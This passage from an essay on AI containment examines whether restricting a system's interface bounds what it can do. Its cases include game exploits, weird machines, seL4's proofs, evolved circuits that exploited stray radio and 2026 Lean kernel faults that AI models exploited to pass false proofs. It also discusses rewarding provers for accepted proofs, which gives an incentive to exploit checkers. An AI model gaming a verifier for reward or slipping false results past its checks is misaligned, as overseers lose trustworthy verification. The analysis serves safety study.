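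An earlier run on TASVideos shows how button presses can become a program. Stunning a flying block in a certain way makes the game create an object numbered 250, which is not a valid object number. The game tries to run the object's code anyway, and the processor ends up in the part of memory that records which buttons are pressed and executes that data as instructions. The run uses four controllers for this last step because one supplies too little data at once.

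Such faults can stay hidden for decades. FinalBoss' *Super Mario Bros just got its "holy grail" glitch*, from a small gaming site, reports that players have found a way to run their own code in the original Super Mario Bros. after four decades of searching for glitches. The method works only on the version for a Japanese disk drive, not on the standard cartridge. If the report is right, the fact that no such exploit was known for forty years was poor evidence that the disk version had none.

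The people who found these exploits relied on knowing how the game stores its data and what the processor does with each number, because skill at the game was not enough. An agent rewarded for finishing levels could become far better than any person at running and jumping and still be very unlikely to hit on the right sequence by chance.

### Weird machines

Security researchers call what these players found a "weird machine". Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?* traces the term to a talk that described exploitation as finding a machine inside the target and programming it with carefully chosen inputs. The security researcher Thomas Dullien defined the idea precisely in his 2017 paper *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*.

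The *intended machine* is the program as its developer meant it to work. It has a set of states, such as "Mario is standing on this block with three lives", and rules for how each input changes the state. Nobody can build this machine directly, so the developer writes code that makes a general-purpose processor simulate it. The processor can be in vastly more states than the intended machine has.

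Dullien divides all the states of the real processor and its memory as follows:

$$Q_{\text{cpu}} = Q_{\text{sane}} \cup Q_{\text{trans}} \cup Q_{\text{weird}}$$

Each state in $Q_{\text{sane}}$ represents a state of the intended machine. States in $Q_{\text{trans}}$ occur briefly while the processor moves between sane states. All other states are in $Q_{\text{weird}}$ and have no meaning in the intended machine. For example, a game is in a weird state if it holds an object numbered 250 when no such object exists.

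A processor that enters a weird state usually keeps running the same code. The developer wrote that code for sensible states, so its steps do something else in a weird one. Each input still triggers one of these steps, so a person can choose inputs that string the steps together into a computation. The result is in effect a program in a language that nobody designed. Such a program is an exploit if it breaks a security property that the developer wanted to guarantee, such as keeping a password secret.

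Because this language is awkward, attackers usually try to control which instruction the processor runs next, so that they can use the processor's ordinary, well-documented language instead. The Super Mario World players did this when they made the processor read the buttons as instructions. But Dullien shows that an attacker can do serious damage without diverting the processor from the program's own code.

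Someone who knew a game's rules and code perfectly could still be wrong about which outcomes are reachable, because that also depends on the device running it. TASVideos' earlier run, for example, replaced one that relied on an emulator bug and so did not work on the actual console.

Much of this favours the capability view. The outcomes an agent can reach depend on the actual machine, not the intended one that the designers modelled. Dullien thinks that someone with enough time to prepare can exploit most software, and that complexity in a program helps the attacker. He also lists flaws that many experts considered harmless until somebody exploited them.

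### Proving that a program cannot be exploited

Yet Dullien also proves that one small program is safe from a powerful attacker. The program stores up to 5,000 pairs of a password and a secret, both 32-bit numbers. When someone sends a stored password, the program returns the matching secret and deletes the pair. The program is secure if an attacker can do no better than guess, meaning that someone who gets $k$ answers from it has at most a $k/2^{32}$ chance of seeing another person's secret. The attacker may use any strategy, and may also stop the program once, at any point, and flip any one bit in memory outside seven protected cells.

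He then compares two versions of the program. One stores its pairs in a linked list, in which each entry also contains the address of the next. The attack on it goes like this:

1. The attacker stores and retrieves some pairs so that one of the attacker's own entries lies just before the victim's in memory.
2. The attacker flips a bit in an address, which now points one cell too far along. The program reads the attacker's secret as if it were a password, and takes the cell with the victim's password to be part of the same entry.
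3. The attacker sends that "password". The program deletes the supposed entry and, in doing so, writes an address over the victim's password.
4. The attacker knows that the address is 12, sends 12 as the password and receives the victim's secret.

The other version is slower and simpler. It keeps the pairs in a fixed row of slots and searches them one by one, so there are no addresses to corrupt. A flipped bit can change a password or a secret, or give two entries the same password, but little else. Dullien shows that an attacker who cannot flip bits could get the same results with at most 10,000 extra steps. With $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) possible numbers, 10,000 extra guesses raise the chance of guessing correctly by only about two in a million.

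The interface view needs this kind of result because it holds for every strategy, including those that no person has thought of or would understand, so a more competent attacker gains nothing. But the result requires an exact description of the intended machine, a precise security property, a correct model of the computer and a limit on how the attacker can interfere. It does not cover an attacker who flips two bits, or one who can reach the protected cells. Dullien also assumes that the simple version is secure when nobody flips any bits, and he lists what a flip can do by inspecting the code, without a written proof.

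For most software, including Super Mario World, developers never wrote an exact description of the intended machine, so nobody can even state the theorem that the program implements that machine.

### What the proof of seL4 covers

Programmers have met the first of these conditions for at least one important piece of software, the seL4 kernel. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls which programs may use which parts of memory and which devices. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) published a computer-checked proof that seL4's code always follows its specification. The proof rules out whole classes of mistakes, such as writing past the end of a storage area. In Dullien's terms, mistakes in the verified code cannot put the kernel into a weird state.

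Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, explains that this was feasible because the kernel is small. A later proof about information flow covers 8,830 lines of C code. Heiser notes that several commercial kernels of a similar design have had critical vulnerabilities, so small size alone is not enough.

The original proof assumed that the hardware, the compiler (which translates C into processor instructions), and some hand-written low-level code were correct. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, users no longer have to trust the compiler on processors where an automatic tool checks its output. They still have to trust the code that starts the machine and the low-level code, which programmers have reviewed by hand. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the kernel, puts the low-level code at about 600 lines and adds that the hardware must be free of tampering. The result also depends on the program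 that checked the proof.

The information-flow proof shows that one program cannot pass secrets to another through the kernel's own storage, but it does not cover timing channels, which are a further gap. For example, a program that knows a secret can encode it by filling some parts of the cache, a small, fast memory inside the processor, and leaving others empty. Another program can then recover the pattern by measuring how long its own memory accesses take. This is a side channel, like the clicking relay in the lamp example. *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection* (Liang, 2025) describes mechanisms in seL4 that are meant to close such channels, but the proof that they work was still unfinished in November 2025.

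Greater competence doesn't let a program get around what the proof establishes, but it may help the program break one of the proof's assumptions. Dullien cites a hardware flaw called Rowhammer, in which software that repeatedly accesses some cells of a memory chip can flip bits in neighbouring cells. A program that can exploit this flaw may be able to make the hardware misbehave without physical access. The proof also doesn't cover what happens once a permitted message leaves the machine. If the owner lets a program send email, seL4 will deliver an email that deceives its reader.

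### The bound that total control leaves in place

The Super Nintendo illustrates a cruder bound, which holds even when the software has faults. Suppose some button sequence can make the console run any program. Let $P$ be the set of all outcomes the console could produce under any program. The outcomes players can reach through the controller, $R$, must then lie inside $P$, however many faults the game contains. We can work out what is in $P$ without finding those faults, because it depends on the console's hardware and what that hardware is connected to.

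A Super Nintendo can send pictures and sound to a television and write to the small save memory in some cartridges. Without a network connection, it cannot send an email or change a file on another computer. Players have since gone beyond Masterjun's simple games. *Submission #10588* (IgorOliveira66X, 2026), presented in July 2026, is a showcase of more than two and a half hours that again takes total control of the game, but all of it still appears on the television.

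The bound has exceptions. A viewer can act on what the screen shows, the processor gives off some radio noise, and someone could plug a networked device into a controller port. The bound also does not apply to most modern equipment. Current consoles connect to the internet, and OpenAI trained its hide-and-seek agents with software spread across many computers. For such a system, $P$ includes whatever those computers can reach, so its designers must either disconnect the machines or rely on the software being correct.

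## Evolved circuits that used their physical surroundings

The bound on what a hacked Super Nintendo could do relies on people knowing what its hardware can do. In two experiments with electronic circuits, a genetic algorithm working directly on the hardware found designs that relied on physical effects nobody had planned for. A genetic algorithm is a kind of evolutionary algorithm that makes each new generation of designs by mixing and randomly altering the better designs of the last.

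### A chip that told two tones apart

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose small logic cells software can reconnect. He gave the evolutionary algorithm a 10 × 10 corner of the chip, with one input and one output. A string of 1,800 bits, 18 per cell, set what each cell did and how it connected to its four neighbours. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts during one and 0 volts during the other.

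A clock would make this task easy, because the circuit could use it to time each wave. Thompson supplied no clock and no components outside the chip. Each cell passes on a signal within a few nanoseconds, whereas one wave of the slower tone lasts a millisecond. Many people thought the task was impossible.

The population of 50 designs began as random strings. A computer loaded each design onto the real chip, played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured the average output voltage for each tone. The design's score was the absolute difference between the two averages. The next generation consisted of the best design, unchanged, and 49 offspring of designs chosen by rank, with an average of 2.7 random changes per offspring.

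The best of the random designs put out a constant 5 volts. By generation 650, its descendants were responding differently to the two tones. By generation 3,500, the output looked perfect apart from rare spikes, which disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson stopped at generation 5,000, after about 250,000 five-second tests. The tests took two to three weeks, while he worked on something else.

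Thompson tested which cells the final circuit needed by fixing their outputs at constant values one after another, keeping each change that did no harm. Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered, and some of these had no connected path to the output. Fixing one of the unconnected cells in the top-left corner caused only stray pulses or a short delay. Fixing another made the circuit much worse, although no other cell used its output. Thompson suggests that these cells affected their neighbours through the shared power wiring or through electromagnetic coupling.

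The circuit also depended on its surroundings. It worked perfectly over the 10 °C range in which the population had evolved. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43 °C or cooled it to 23.5 °C, the output became unsteady for one of the tones. When he loaded the final population into a different part of the chip, the best design's score fell by about 7%. Another design in the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. The original design also did worse on a second chip of the same model.

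### An oscillator that turned out to be a radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose voltage rises and falls at a steady rate. Engineers usually set the rate with a capacitor, which stores charge and releases it through a resistor, but large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip. Layzell wanted an oscillator that ran at 25 kHz without capacitors. He plugged ten transistors into a board of programmable switches and used the genetic algorithm to select which switches to close.

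The computer sampled each circuit's output 20 times at intervals of 100 microseconds, so it judged a circuit on 2 milliseconds of behaviour, or 50 cycles at the target frequency. The scoring rule was:

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} a + k\,\dfrac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\,\bigl(f_{\text{target}} - |f_{\text{target}} - f|\bigr) & \text{if } f > 60 \text{ Hz} \\[4pt] a & \text{if } f \le 60 \text{ Hz} \end{cases}$$

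Here $a$ is the average amplitude (the strength of the signal), $f$ is the average frequency, $k$ is a constant, and $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest of the 20 frequencies. The fraction rewards a steady frequency, and the bracket is largest when $f$ equals the target. The separate term $a$ rewards any strong signal, even noise. Layzell added it because a network of transistors is extremely unlikely to oscillate by chance. When he rewarded only oscillation, the search had no partial successes to improve on.

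Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope, which displays voltage over time, showed that they did not oscillate stably. Their signals were only 10 to 50 millivolts, and the frequency fluctuated rapidly. These circuits had apparently amplified radio signals from nearby computers, and those signals were steady enough over 2 milliseconds to earn a good score.

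A radio receiver needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The printed metal tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial and led to an open switch, whose resistance of at least 100 million ohms made the input sensitive enough. Many of the circuits that failed to oscillate were so sensitive that their output voltage rose when someone's hand came close.

Layzell chose the 60 Hz limit in the scoring rule so that circuits would get no frequency credit for picking up the 50 Hz hum of the British mains supply. The limit did nothing about radio waves at higher frequencies, which fits the capability view's premise that designers can rule out only the plans they think of.

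Other circuits relied on equipment in the room. Some worked only while the oscilloscope was attached, because current flowed through it to ground. Some stopped oscillating when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, despite extensive filtering of the power supply.

### How little intelligence the search needed

Neither genetic algorithm had any information about radio, power wiring or soldering irons, so the circuits' use of unmodelled physical effects did not come from high intelligence. Bird and Layzell think that a device can develop new senses in this way if it exists in the physical world, its parts have no fixed roles, and those parts respond to many kinds of stimulus. None of these conditions concerns the ability of the search process.

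They compare the radio with an even simpler device, which the cybernetician Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958. Pask put platinum electrodes into a solution of ferrous sulphate and passed a limited current between them. Threads of iron grew where the most current flowed and dissolved where it stopped. Whenever the device did what he wanted, Pask rewarded it with more current, which let it grow. In about half a day he trained one to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz tone, though he had not built in a microphone. He grew others that detected magnetism or acidity.

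Finding these unplanned solutions took little intelligence, as it did with the StarCraft agents that ran away. Nobody tested searchers of different ability on the same board, but two features of the experiments suggest that intelligence would still matter.

Simple searches need a reward for each small step. Thompson's earlier attempts failed because his scoring method checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold, so slight improvements did not raise the score. An engineer building a radio could connect an aerial, an amplifier and a filter without a reward after each part. A more capable search may therefore be able to follow a plan whose early steps bring no gain, which a simple search cannot do.

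A simple search also has to test its designs on physical hardware. Layzell simulated one of his oscillators with all the stray capacitance he expected, and the simulated circuits did not oscillate, so an algorithm that worked only in that simulation could not have found these designs. Limiting the number of physical trials would therefore hold back a genetic algorithm considerably, but it would have less effect on a system that knew enough physics to get the design right at the first attempt.

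Human engineers are far more intelligent than a genetic algorithm, yet they had not produced designs like Thompson's. Thompson explains that to design such a circuit on paper, a person would need equations for how all its pieces of metal and silicon interact. Engineers avoid this by dividing a circuit into parts and restricting how the parts can affect one another, which lets them understand their designs but rules out most of the possible ones.

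### Clocks and fixed signal levels

The most important of these restrictions is digital design, which has two main rules. First, each logic gate drives its output close to either the full voltage or zero, and the next gate treats anything near those levels as a 1 or a 0. A small disturbance from a neighbouring wire therefore disappears at the next gate. Second, stored values change only at the ticks of a clock, which are far enough apart for every gate to settle. If heat makes a gate slightly slower, the result at the next tick is the same.

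In *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences*, Thompson, Harvey and Husbands (1996) describe strict synchronisation to a clock as a constraint that engineers accept so that they can analyse what they build. In *On Evolvable Hardware*, Gordon and Bentley note that some designers treat components as perfect digital gates, although they are analogue devices that amplify strongly. They think the growing use of such abstractions wastes circuits' potential.

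The waste is useful for safety because the two rules restrict the interface, closing most of the paths by which temperature, stray capacitance or a nearby radio source could influence the result. Like the shutter over the lamp's window, the rules work even if nobody has listed those influences, and regardless of who or what chose the design. Thompson's experiment would have lost little by following them, since a clock makes the task easy.

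The makers of Thompson's chip intended its cells to work as digital logic gates, but the chip is digital in practice only when its configuration follows certain rules, and nothing enforced them. The algorithm was free to connect the cells in loops with no clock, and in that arrangement they behaved as the amplifiers they physically are. A filter that accepted only clocked configurations would have prevented this.

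The rules also control what enters a circuit more than what leaves it. The computers that supplied the evolved radio's signal were ordinary digital machines that followed both rules and still gave off radio waves. Digital design therefore leaves side channels such as radio noise open, and Rowhammer shows that software can sometimes disturb digital memory too.

### Testing circuits under varied conditions

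Thompson wanted evolved circuits to be dependable without giving up the freedom that made them efficient. His 1996 paper proposes testing every design on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, and scoring it on its performance across all of them. He later built equipment for this and called it the Evolvatron. According to *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter, 2021), he concluded that the conditions during evolution are critical to whether the finished circuit keeps working.

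Their own results on a modern chip agree. They evolved an oscillator without a clock and loaded it onto three other chips of the same model. It produced no output on two of them and a completely different frequency on the third. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output dropped to zero, and normal behaviour returned when the chip cooled.

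Garvie, Flascher and colleagues, including Thompson, report a more encouraging result in *Evolved Transistor Array Robot Controllers* (2020). They evolved circuits to control a small wheeled robot. In some experiments they required a circuit to work in several areas of the chip, and they obtained circuits that did. This was a milder test than the one Thompson proposed, because all the areas were on one chip.

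Varied testing and digital rules both reduce reliance on accidents of the surroundings. Varied testing leaves the same outcomes reachable but changes which one the search selects. A design that depends on one chip's peculiarities scores badly on the other nine, so the algorithm drops it. But if all ten chips were in the same laboratory, near the same computers, a design that used the computers' radio signals could still score well on every chip. Thompson says success is uncertain because nobody can expose the circuits to every combination of conditions. A digital rule such as a clock also protects against many untested conditions.

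### How far the effects reached

None of the evolved circuits did any reported harm. The radio received signals and sent its output to a measuring device. It changed nothing beyond the laboratory bench, and the worst result was a misleading score and some wasted time. The effective action space had grown to include something Layzell never modelled, but the worst outcome in it had hardly changed.

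The unplanned effects were mostly ways for the surroundings to influence the circuit, so they only partly support Yudkowsky's radio example. Getting onto a wireless network requires sending as well as receiving, and Layzell's scoring rule did not reward sending anything. The algorithm could also rewire the board, whereas a chess program on an ordinary computer cannot choose how the processor's transistors connect.

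The wiring of Thompson's chip gave it further protection. Its internal connections run in one direction only, so no configuration can join two outputs or damage the chip. Thompson could therefore let the algorithm try any of the $2^{1800}$ possible strings without checking them. This is a clear success for the interface view, because the chip's makers had ruled out one kind of bad outcome for every design, including one they did not foresee, a tone discriminator that used unconnected cells.

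The consequences of a circuit's output depend mainly on what it is connected to, just as the same switch could control a lamp or a floodgate. Garvie and colleagues connected their circuits to a robot with a radius of 6.5 centimetres in a plywood box about a metre long, where a mistake meant bumping into a wall or an obstacle.

An unplanned input can matter a great deal when the output controls something dangerous. If one of Layzell's hand-sensitive circuits controlled a motor, a person could change the motor's speed by standing near the circuit, and a radio source could change it from further away. An extra input can also undermine a safeguard that depends on a system not having certain information, such as KataGo having none about anything outside the game. The evolved radio could not interpret the signals it received, but a more capable system might be able to learn from them.

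## Theorem provers and the false proofs a checker accepted

The evolved circuits could use any physical effect in their surroundings, but an AI system that proves theorems can only write text, which a separate program checks by fixed logical rules. The best-known checker is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began developing at Microsoft Research in 2013. Mathematicians now rely on it for AI-written proofs that are too long for anyone to read. Yet in the summer of 2026, people working with AI models got Lean to accept several "proofs" of false statements.

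### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that lets people write mathematics in a form that a computer can check. It deals with a proof in three steps:

1. A person or an AI system writes source text, which states a theorem and gives either the proof or instructions for building one.
2. A program called the elaborator translates the text into a proof object, which spells out every step of the argument in a very small formal language.
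3. A much smaller program, the kernel, checks the proof object and accepts or rejects it.

In the formal language, a statement is a *type*, and a proof of it is an expression of that type. For example, a proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B, so the kernel only has to check what the function takes and returns. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* compares the kernel to an auditor, who can tell whether a company's accounts balance without knowing its business.

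The elaborator is very large, and users can add their own notation and programs to it. Its translation mistakes should do little harm, because the kernel rejects a proof object that doesn't prove the theorem. No similar check catches the kernel's own faults, which are rarely small. Lean has a statement called False, which should have no proof. Since anything follows from a contradiction, a person who gets the kernel to accept one proof of False can extend it into a "proof" of any theorem.

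### The provability oracle

Yudkowsky's example of a machine with very simple options is even more restricted. People give it a mathematical statement, and it reports only whether the statement can be proved in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the standard axioms of mathematics. One way to build such an oracle would be to have an untrusted AI system send proofs to a checker, with people seeing only the checker's verdict.

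If the axioms are consistent and the checker is sound, meaning that it accepts only proofs of statements that follow from the axioms, then it can't accept proofs of both a statement and its negation. The system cannot get a false claim accepted, although it can withhold a proof that it has. This looks like the safest useful output a system could give, because each verdict carries only one bit and the person reading it sees no argument that could mislead them.

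But the system's commands are the proofs it writes, and a proof can run to millions of lines. Only the channel from the checker to people is narrow. If the checker has a fault that the system can exploit, a verdict of "proven" no longer shows that the theorem is true.

Ordinary Lean source text is an even wider channel, because a user's additions to the elaborator run as programs while Lean reads the file. These programs can change what the file appears to mean or write to the computer's disk. The release notes from Lean (2026) therefore recommend a tool called comparator for proofs that may be written to deceive. It translates the source text inside a sandbox and passes on only a file of definitions and proof objects, none of which runs as a program. It also compares the theorem in the file with the one people asked for.

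### False proofs before the summer of 2026

The first well-known case came in 2025, when DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model built to write Lean proofs, produced invalid proofs that Lean accepted. The fault was in Lean's front end, the software between the user and the kernel, and didn't involve the kernel itself.

Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, calls that case very subtle and gives a much simpler trick. The writer of a file can make the plus sign mean multiplication in that file. Lean then accepts a proof of 1 + 0 = 0, because 1 × 0 is 0, and displays the theorem as 1 + 0 = 0. Several of the official checking tools reported no error. The kernel made no mistake, because the statement it checked is true, but people may read it as a different statement.

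In March 2026, people directing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 derived seven proofs of False in Rocq, an older proof assistant similar to Lean, but none in Lean's official kernel.

### The faults in Lean's kernel

On 22 July 2026, Lean's developers fixed a kernel fault that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. To exploit it, an attacker had to run a program in the same process as the kernel. Such a program could already get an invalid proof accepted in more direct ways, and the fault did not affect people who used comparator.

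The next fault was more serious. The Collatz conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July Ramana Kumar, who works on verified proof checkers, published an AI-assisted "disproof". Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, a separate kernel written in another programming language. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan traced the false disproof to a fault in Lean's kernel and reduced it to a short proof of False. The developers had a fix ready within an hour of his report.

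In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the forum user skybrian quotes the developers' explanation. When one definition refers to another in a certain way, the kernel builds a temporary version of it. This version left out any parameter that the definition never used, so the kernel did not check what had been supplied for that parameter. The elaborator would have caught the nonsense, but a user's program can hand a definition directly to the kernel.

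The current nanoda did check that spot. The older version had an unrelated fault, which Jeremy Chen had reported and the maintainers had already fixed. Kumar's proof placed an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted where Lean's kernel did not check. According to Lean's notes of 28 July, the fault could be exploited even against people using comparator.

More followed in August. The notes of 21 August from Lean describe two further kernel faults for which OpenAI's internal models generated exploits:

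- The kernel remembered which expressions it had found equal and combined those results, so its answer to one question could depend on the order of earlier ones. A crafted proof used this to make two parts of a definition disagree. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported the fault using the company's models, and an OpenAI agent then produced two different exploits.
- When the kernel could not tell whether an expression was a proposition, it assumed that it was not, when it should have rejected the expression. This switched off a rule about what information someone may extract from a proof. Selsam submitted an exploit for this fault too.

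The same notes describe problems in software that the kernel runs on. Lean counts how many places use each object in memory, so that it can free the object when none do. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, this count could overflow, and the kernel could then free memory that was still in use. An attacker could use that to prove False. Old versions of a library for arithmetic with very large numbers could also give wrong results.

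In September the security company Trail of Bits showed Lean displaying its usual check marks beside a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, whose real proof is famously long. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that the company's staff came across the fault while testing GPT-5.6 for code review. The fault was in a function that extracts pieces of text, and the kernel's logic was sound.

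### Stronger models or more effort

De Moura expects more of these. Openwall (2026) quotes him as saying that AIs are "really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels". In March, Opus 4.6 had not led to a proof of False in Lean's kernel, but by late August people using newer models had found at least three faults there. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix for the Collatz fault, suggests that strong models explain why the faults in Lean and nanoda were found within about a week of each other.

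But there are other explanations. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he cannot rule out that his model had seen the report about nanoda. If it had, part of its achievement was using a public hint. The people involved were also not typical users. Kumar had co-written Candle, a checker with a formal proof of its own correctness, and he would have known which parts of a kernel tend to go wrong.

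The developers also began looking harder for faults. Lean's notes of 10 August list 12 changes to the kernel, at least five of which fix soundness faults. Ten of the 12 have reference numbers that are close together and shortly after that of the Collatz fix, which suggests that the fix prompted a burst of checking. Careful checking can find faults without a language model. *Lean4Lean* (2024) found a soundness fault while proving parts of a Lean kernel correct.

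The models clearly helped, and writing two different exploits for a newly reported fault is evidence of skill. But the number of faults found doesn't show how much of the increase came from better models, because the hours, experts and incentives also changed. A version of Lean from before July 2026 now has several known faults, so researchers could test older and newer models on it with the same hints and budget and compare the faults they find. The models would have to be trained before anyone published those faults. Nobody seems to have reported such a comparison.

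Training can give provers an incentive that a Go engine does not have, which is to exploit faults in the checker. If developers reward a model whenever Lean accepts its proof, a false proof that passes earns the same reward as a real one. The release notes do not make clear whether someone asked OpenAI's models to look for faults or the models found them while trying to earn rewards.

### A wager on whether experts would notice

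Two formal-methods researchers have bet $256 on whether a false proof will fool experts. The pessimist wins if, within a year, someone publishes a flawed AI-generated Lean proof of an apparently important result. The proof must pass the checker comparator, and experienced Lean programmers must discuss it for at least 48 hours before anyone finds the flaw. The proof may exploit a fault in Lean or prove a subtly wrong statement. The optimist also expects more faults in Lean and expects AI systems to exploit them, but he is betting that people will notice quickly.

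The pessimist argues that reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat, and that exploits may come from any layer of the computer. He mentions Rowhammer and imagines an innocent-looking proof step that corrupts the checker's memory. This is possible in principle, since the overflowing count in August also arose in a layer below the kernel's logic. But nobody has reported a false proof that uses Rowhammer, and such a proof would have to work on all the different machines used to check it.

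The optimist replies that "Lean is finite". Only so many kinds of things can happen inside it, and he thinks Lean's users collectively understand almost all of them. Greater capability may help a system search the hiding places better, but it doesn't create new ones. In the terms used for the lamp, the effective action space grows while the reachable outcomes stay the same.

He is right about this for any one version of Lean running on given hardware. How much that helps depends on whether people can search those places first. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* lists every version of Lean 4 before the July fix as vulnerable, so nobody had found the Collatz fault sooner, even though the hiding places were finite. Those places also change whenever developers add code, and the release of 10 August alone contained 208 changes.

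His argument from the inert file is stronger. Any exploit of the kernel has to pass through that file, which cannot run programs or alter what the reader sees. Of the five definite soundness faults in the August list, three could not harm people who used comparator, and its designers did not need to know about those three to block them.

The optimist adds that suspicious proofs tend to look odd under some test. If someone writes the bad definition in the Collatz "disproof" as normal source text and reads it back in, Lean reports an error before it reaches the kernel. Experts can invent new tests of this kind after the proof arrives, so the attacker has to design the proof to pass all of them in advance. He worries more about volume, because a model can write 100 million lines with a small exploit hidden among them.

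The bet pays the pessimist only if someone finds the flaw, so a false proof that fooled everybody for the whole year would still win the optimist the money.

### Several kernels

Lean's developers encourage outsiders to write independent kernels. A June 2026 Lean presentation lists three alongside the official C++ kernel: nanoda and nanobruijn, both written in Rust, and lean4lean, written in Lean. When two kernels disagree, they expose faults that running either one alone would not reveal.

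Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains the appeal: a fault in one kernel is unlikely to be present in another. If two kernels each wrongly accepted one false proof in 100, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept only one in 10,000. The faults of July and August show how far this reasoning holds:

| Fault in Lean's official kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
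|---|---|---|
| Unchecked parameter (Collatz) | Did not have it, but an older version had another fault that the same proof exploited | Had the same fault |
| Combined equality results | Caught both exploits | No result reported |
| Unrecognised propositions | Accepted the false proof | Probably did not have the fault |
| Overflowing count | Did not have it | No result reported |

Mistakes in different kernels are sometimes related. The lean4lean programmers copied the official kernel's treatment of the relevant definitions, including its fault, and nanoda mishandled propositions even though a different person wrote it in a different language. Kumar's example shows that an attacker can also put a separate trick for each kernel into a single proof, without finding a mistake that every kernel shares.

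Extra kernels still raise the skill an attacker needs, and an up-to-date nanoda would have caught most of these false proofs. But a sufficiently capable system might find a combination of faults that gets a false proof past every kernel, so several unverified kernels do not provide a limit that holds at every level of competence.

### Verified kernels

A verified kernel comes with a formal proof that it accepts only valid proofs. If that proof is correct, an attacker's skill doesn't change what the kernel's code will accept. As with seL4, the result depends on assumptions about the compiler and the hardware. A proof that the kernel never accepts False must also assume more than Lean's own logic provides, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system as strong as Lean's cannot prove its own consistency.

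Verification helps against such attacks only if it covers the difficult parts. The lean4lean project had proved parts of its kernel correct, but Kumar exploited definitions that were among the last parts not yet verified.

The largest test so far came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude's help and released it as about 17 million lines of Lean. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean community certified it a day later, after running several kernels on an inert export of the proof. Two of those kernels, con-leche and con-ron, have formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.

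Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a log of his own checks, in which all 175,187 files compiled and nanoda accepted the complete export in 28 minutes. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that some procedures were still running on 22 November, including a repeat check of the full export by Lean's standard kernel. Sutherland put the chance that something is wrong at "approximately zero". This estimate is his judgement rather than a calculation, but it seems reasonable because the verified kernels, as well as the others, would have had to accept a false proof.

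### Whether the theorem says what people think

A kernel, even a verified one, cannot check whether a formal statement means what its readers believe it means, so a person has to. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard proposed four questions for any proof that Lean accepts: whether the statement is the right one, whether the files compile, whether they prove exactly that statement, and whether they exploit a fault in Lean.

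The answer was easy for the Riemann hypothesis. Its one-line statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, so Alpöge had not written it himself. The answer was less straightforward for OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, de Moura says people ran the proof through checkers they had built themselves and it passed. Mathematicians were still arguing over whether it answers the original question.

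A capable prover could exploit a loosely worded statement without finding any fault in Lean. The capability view fits this case better than it fits faults in the kernel, because the weakness is that people may misunderstand what they asked for. The best protection is a short statement that people wrote before the prover started work.

### What depends on a false theorem

If Lean accepts a false proof, the immediate result is that somebody believes a false theorem. In pure mathematics this wastes time and may mislead later work. Even a false solution to a famous problem would not bring its author a quick reward. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for the Riemann hypothesis, requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before it pays.

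VulnCheck rates the July fault as medium, at 6.8 out of 10. It assumes a serious effect on the correctness of Lean's results but none on other systems. That is reasonable for Lean alone, but it leaves out the effects of whatever people do because they trust a theorem.

Theorem provers can also check software in use. Google DeepMind has used AI agents to prove that the encryption code in the messaging app Signal matches its specification, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*. The proof that each instruction behaves as expected takes 5.3 million lines of Lean. Metz writes in *Cyber Defence* that several companies hope to verify much of the world's software this way.

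A false proof could persuade people to stop looking for flaws in Signal's code, though it would not introduce one. The risk is greater if the same AI system writes both the program and the proof, because it could introduce a flaw and certify that there is none. In that case, the worst reachable outcome would be whatever an attacker could do with the program.

Even a genuine proof covers only what its theorem states. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* quotes a theorem that if a particular program compresses any data under a gigabyte, decompressing the result returns the original. The theorem does not cover decompressing files that another program produced, and an attacker can send one of those.

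## A data-centre cooling controller held within set limits

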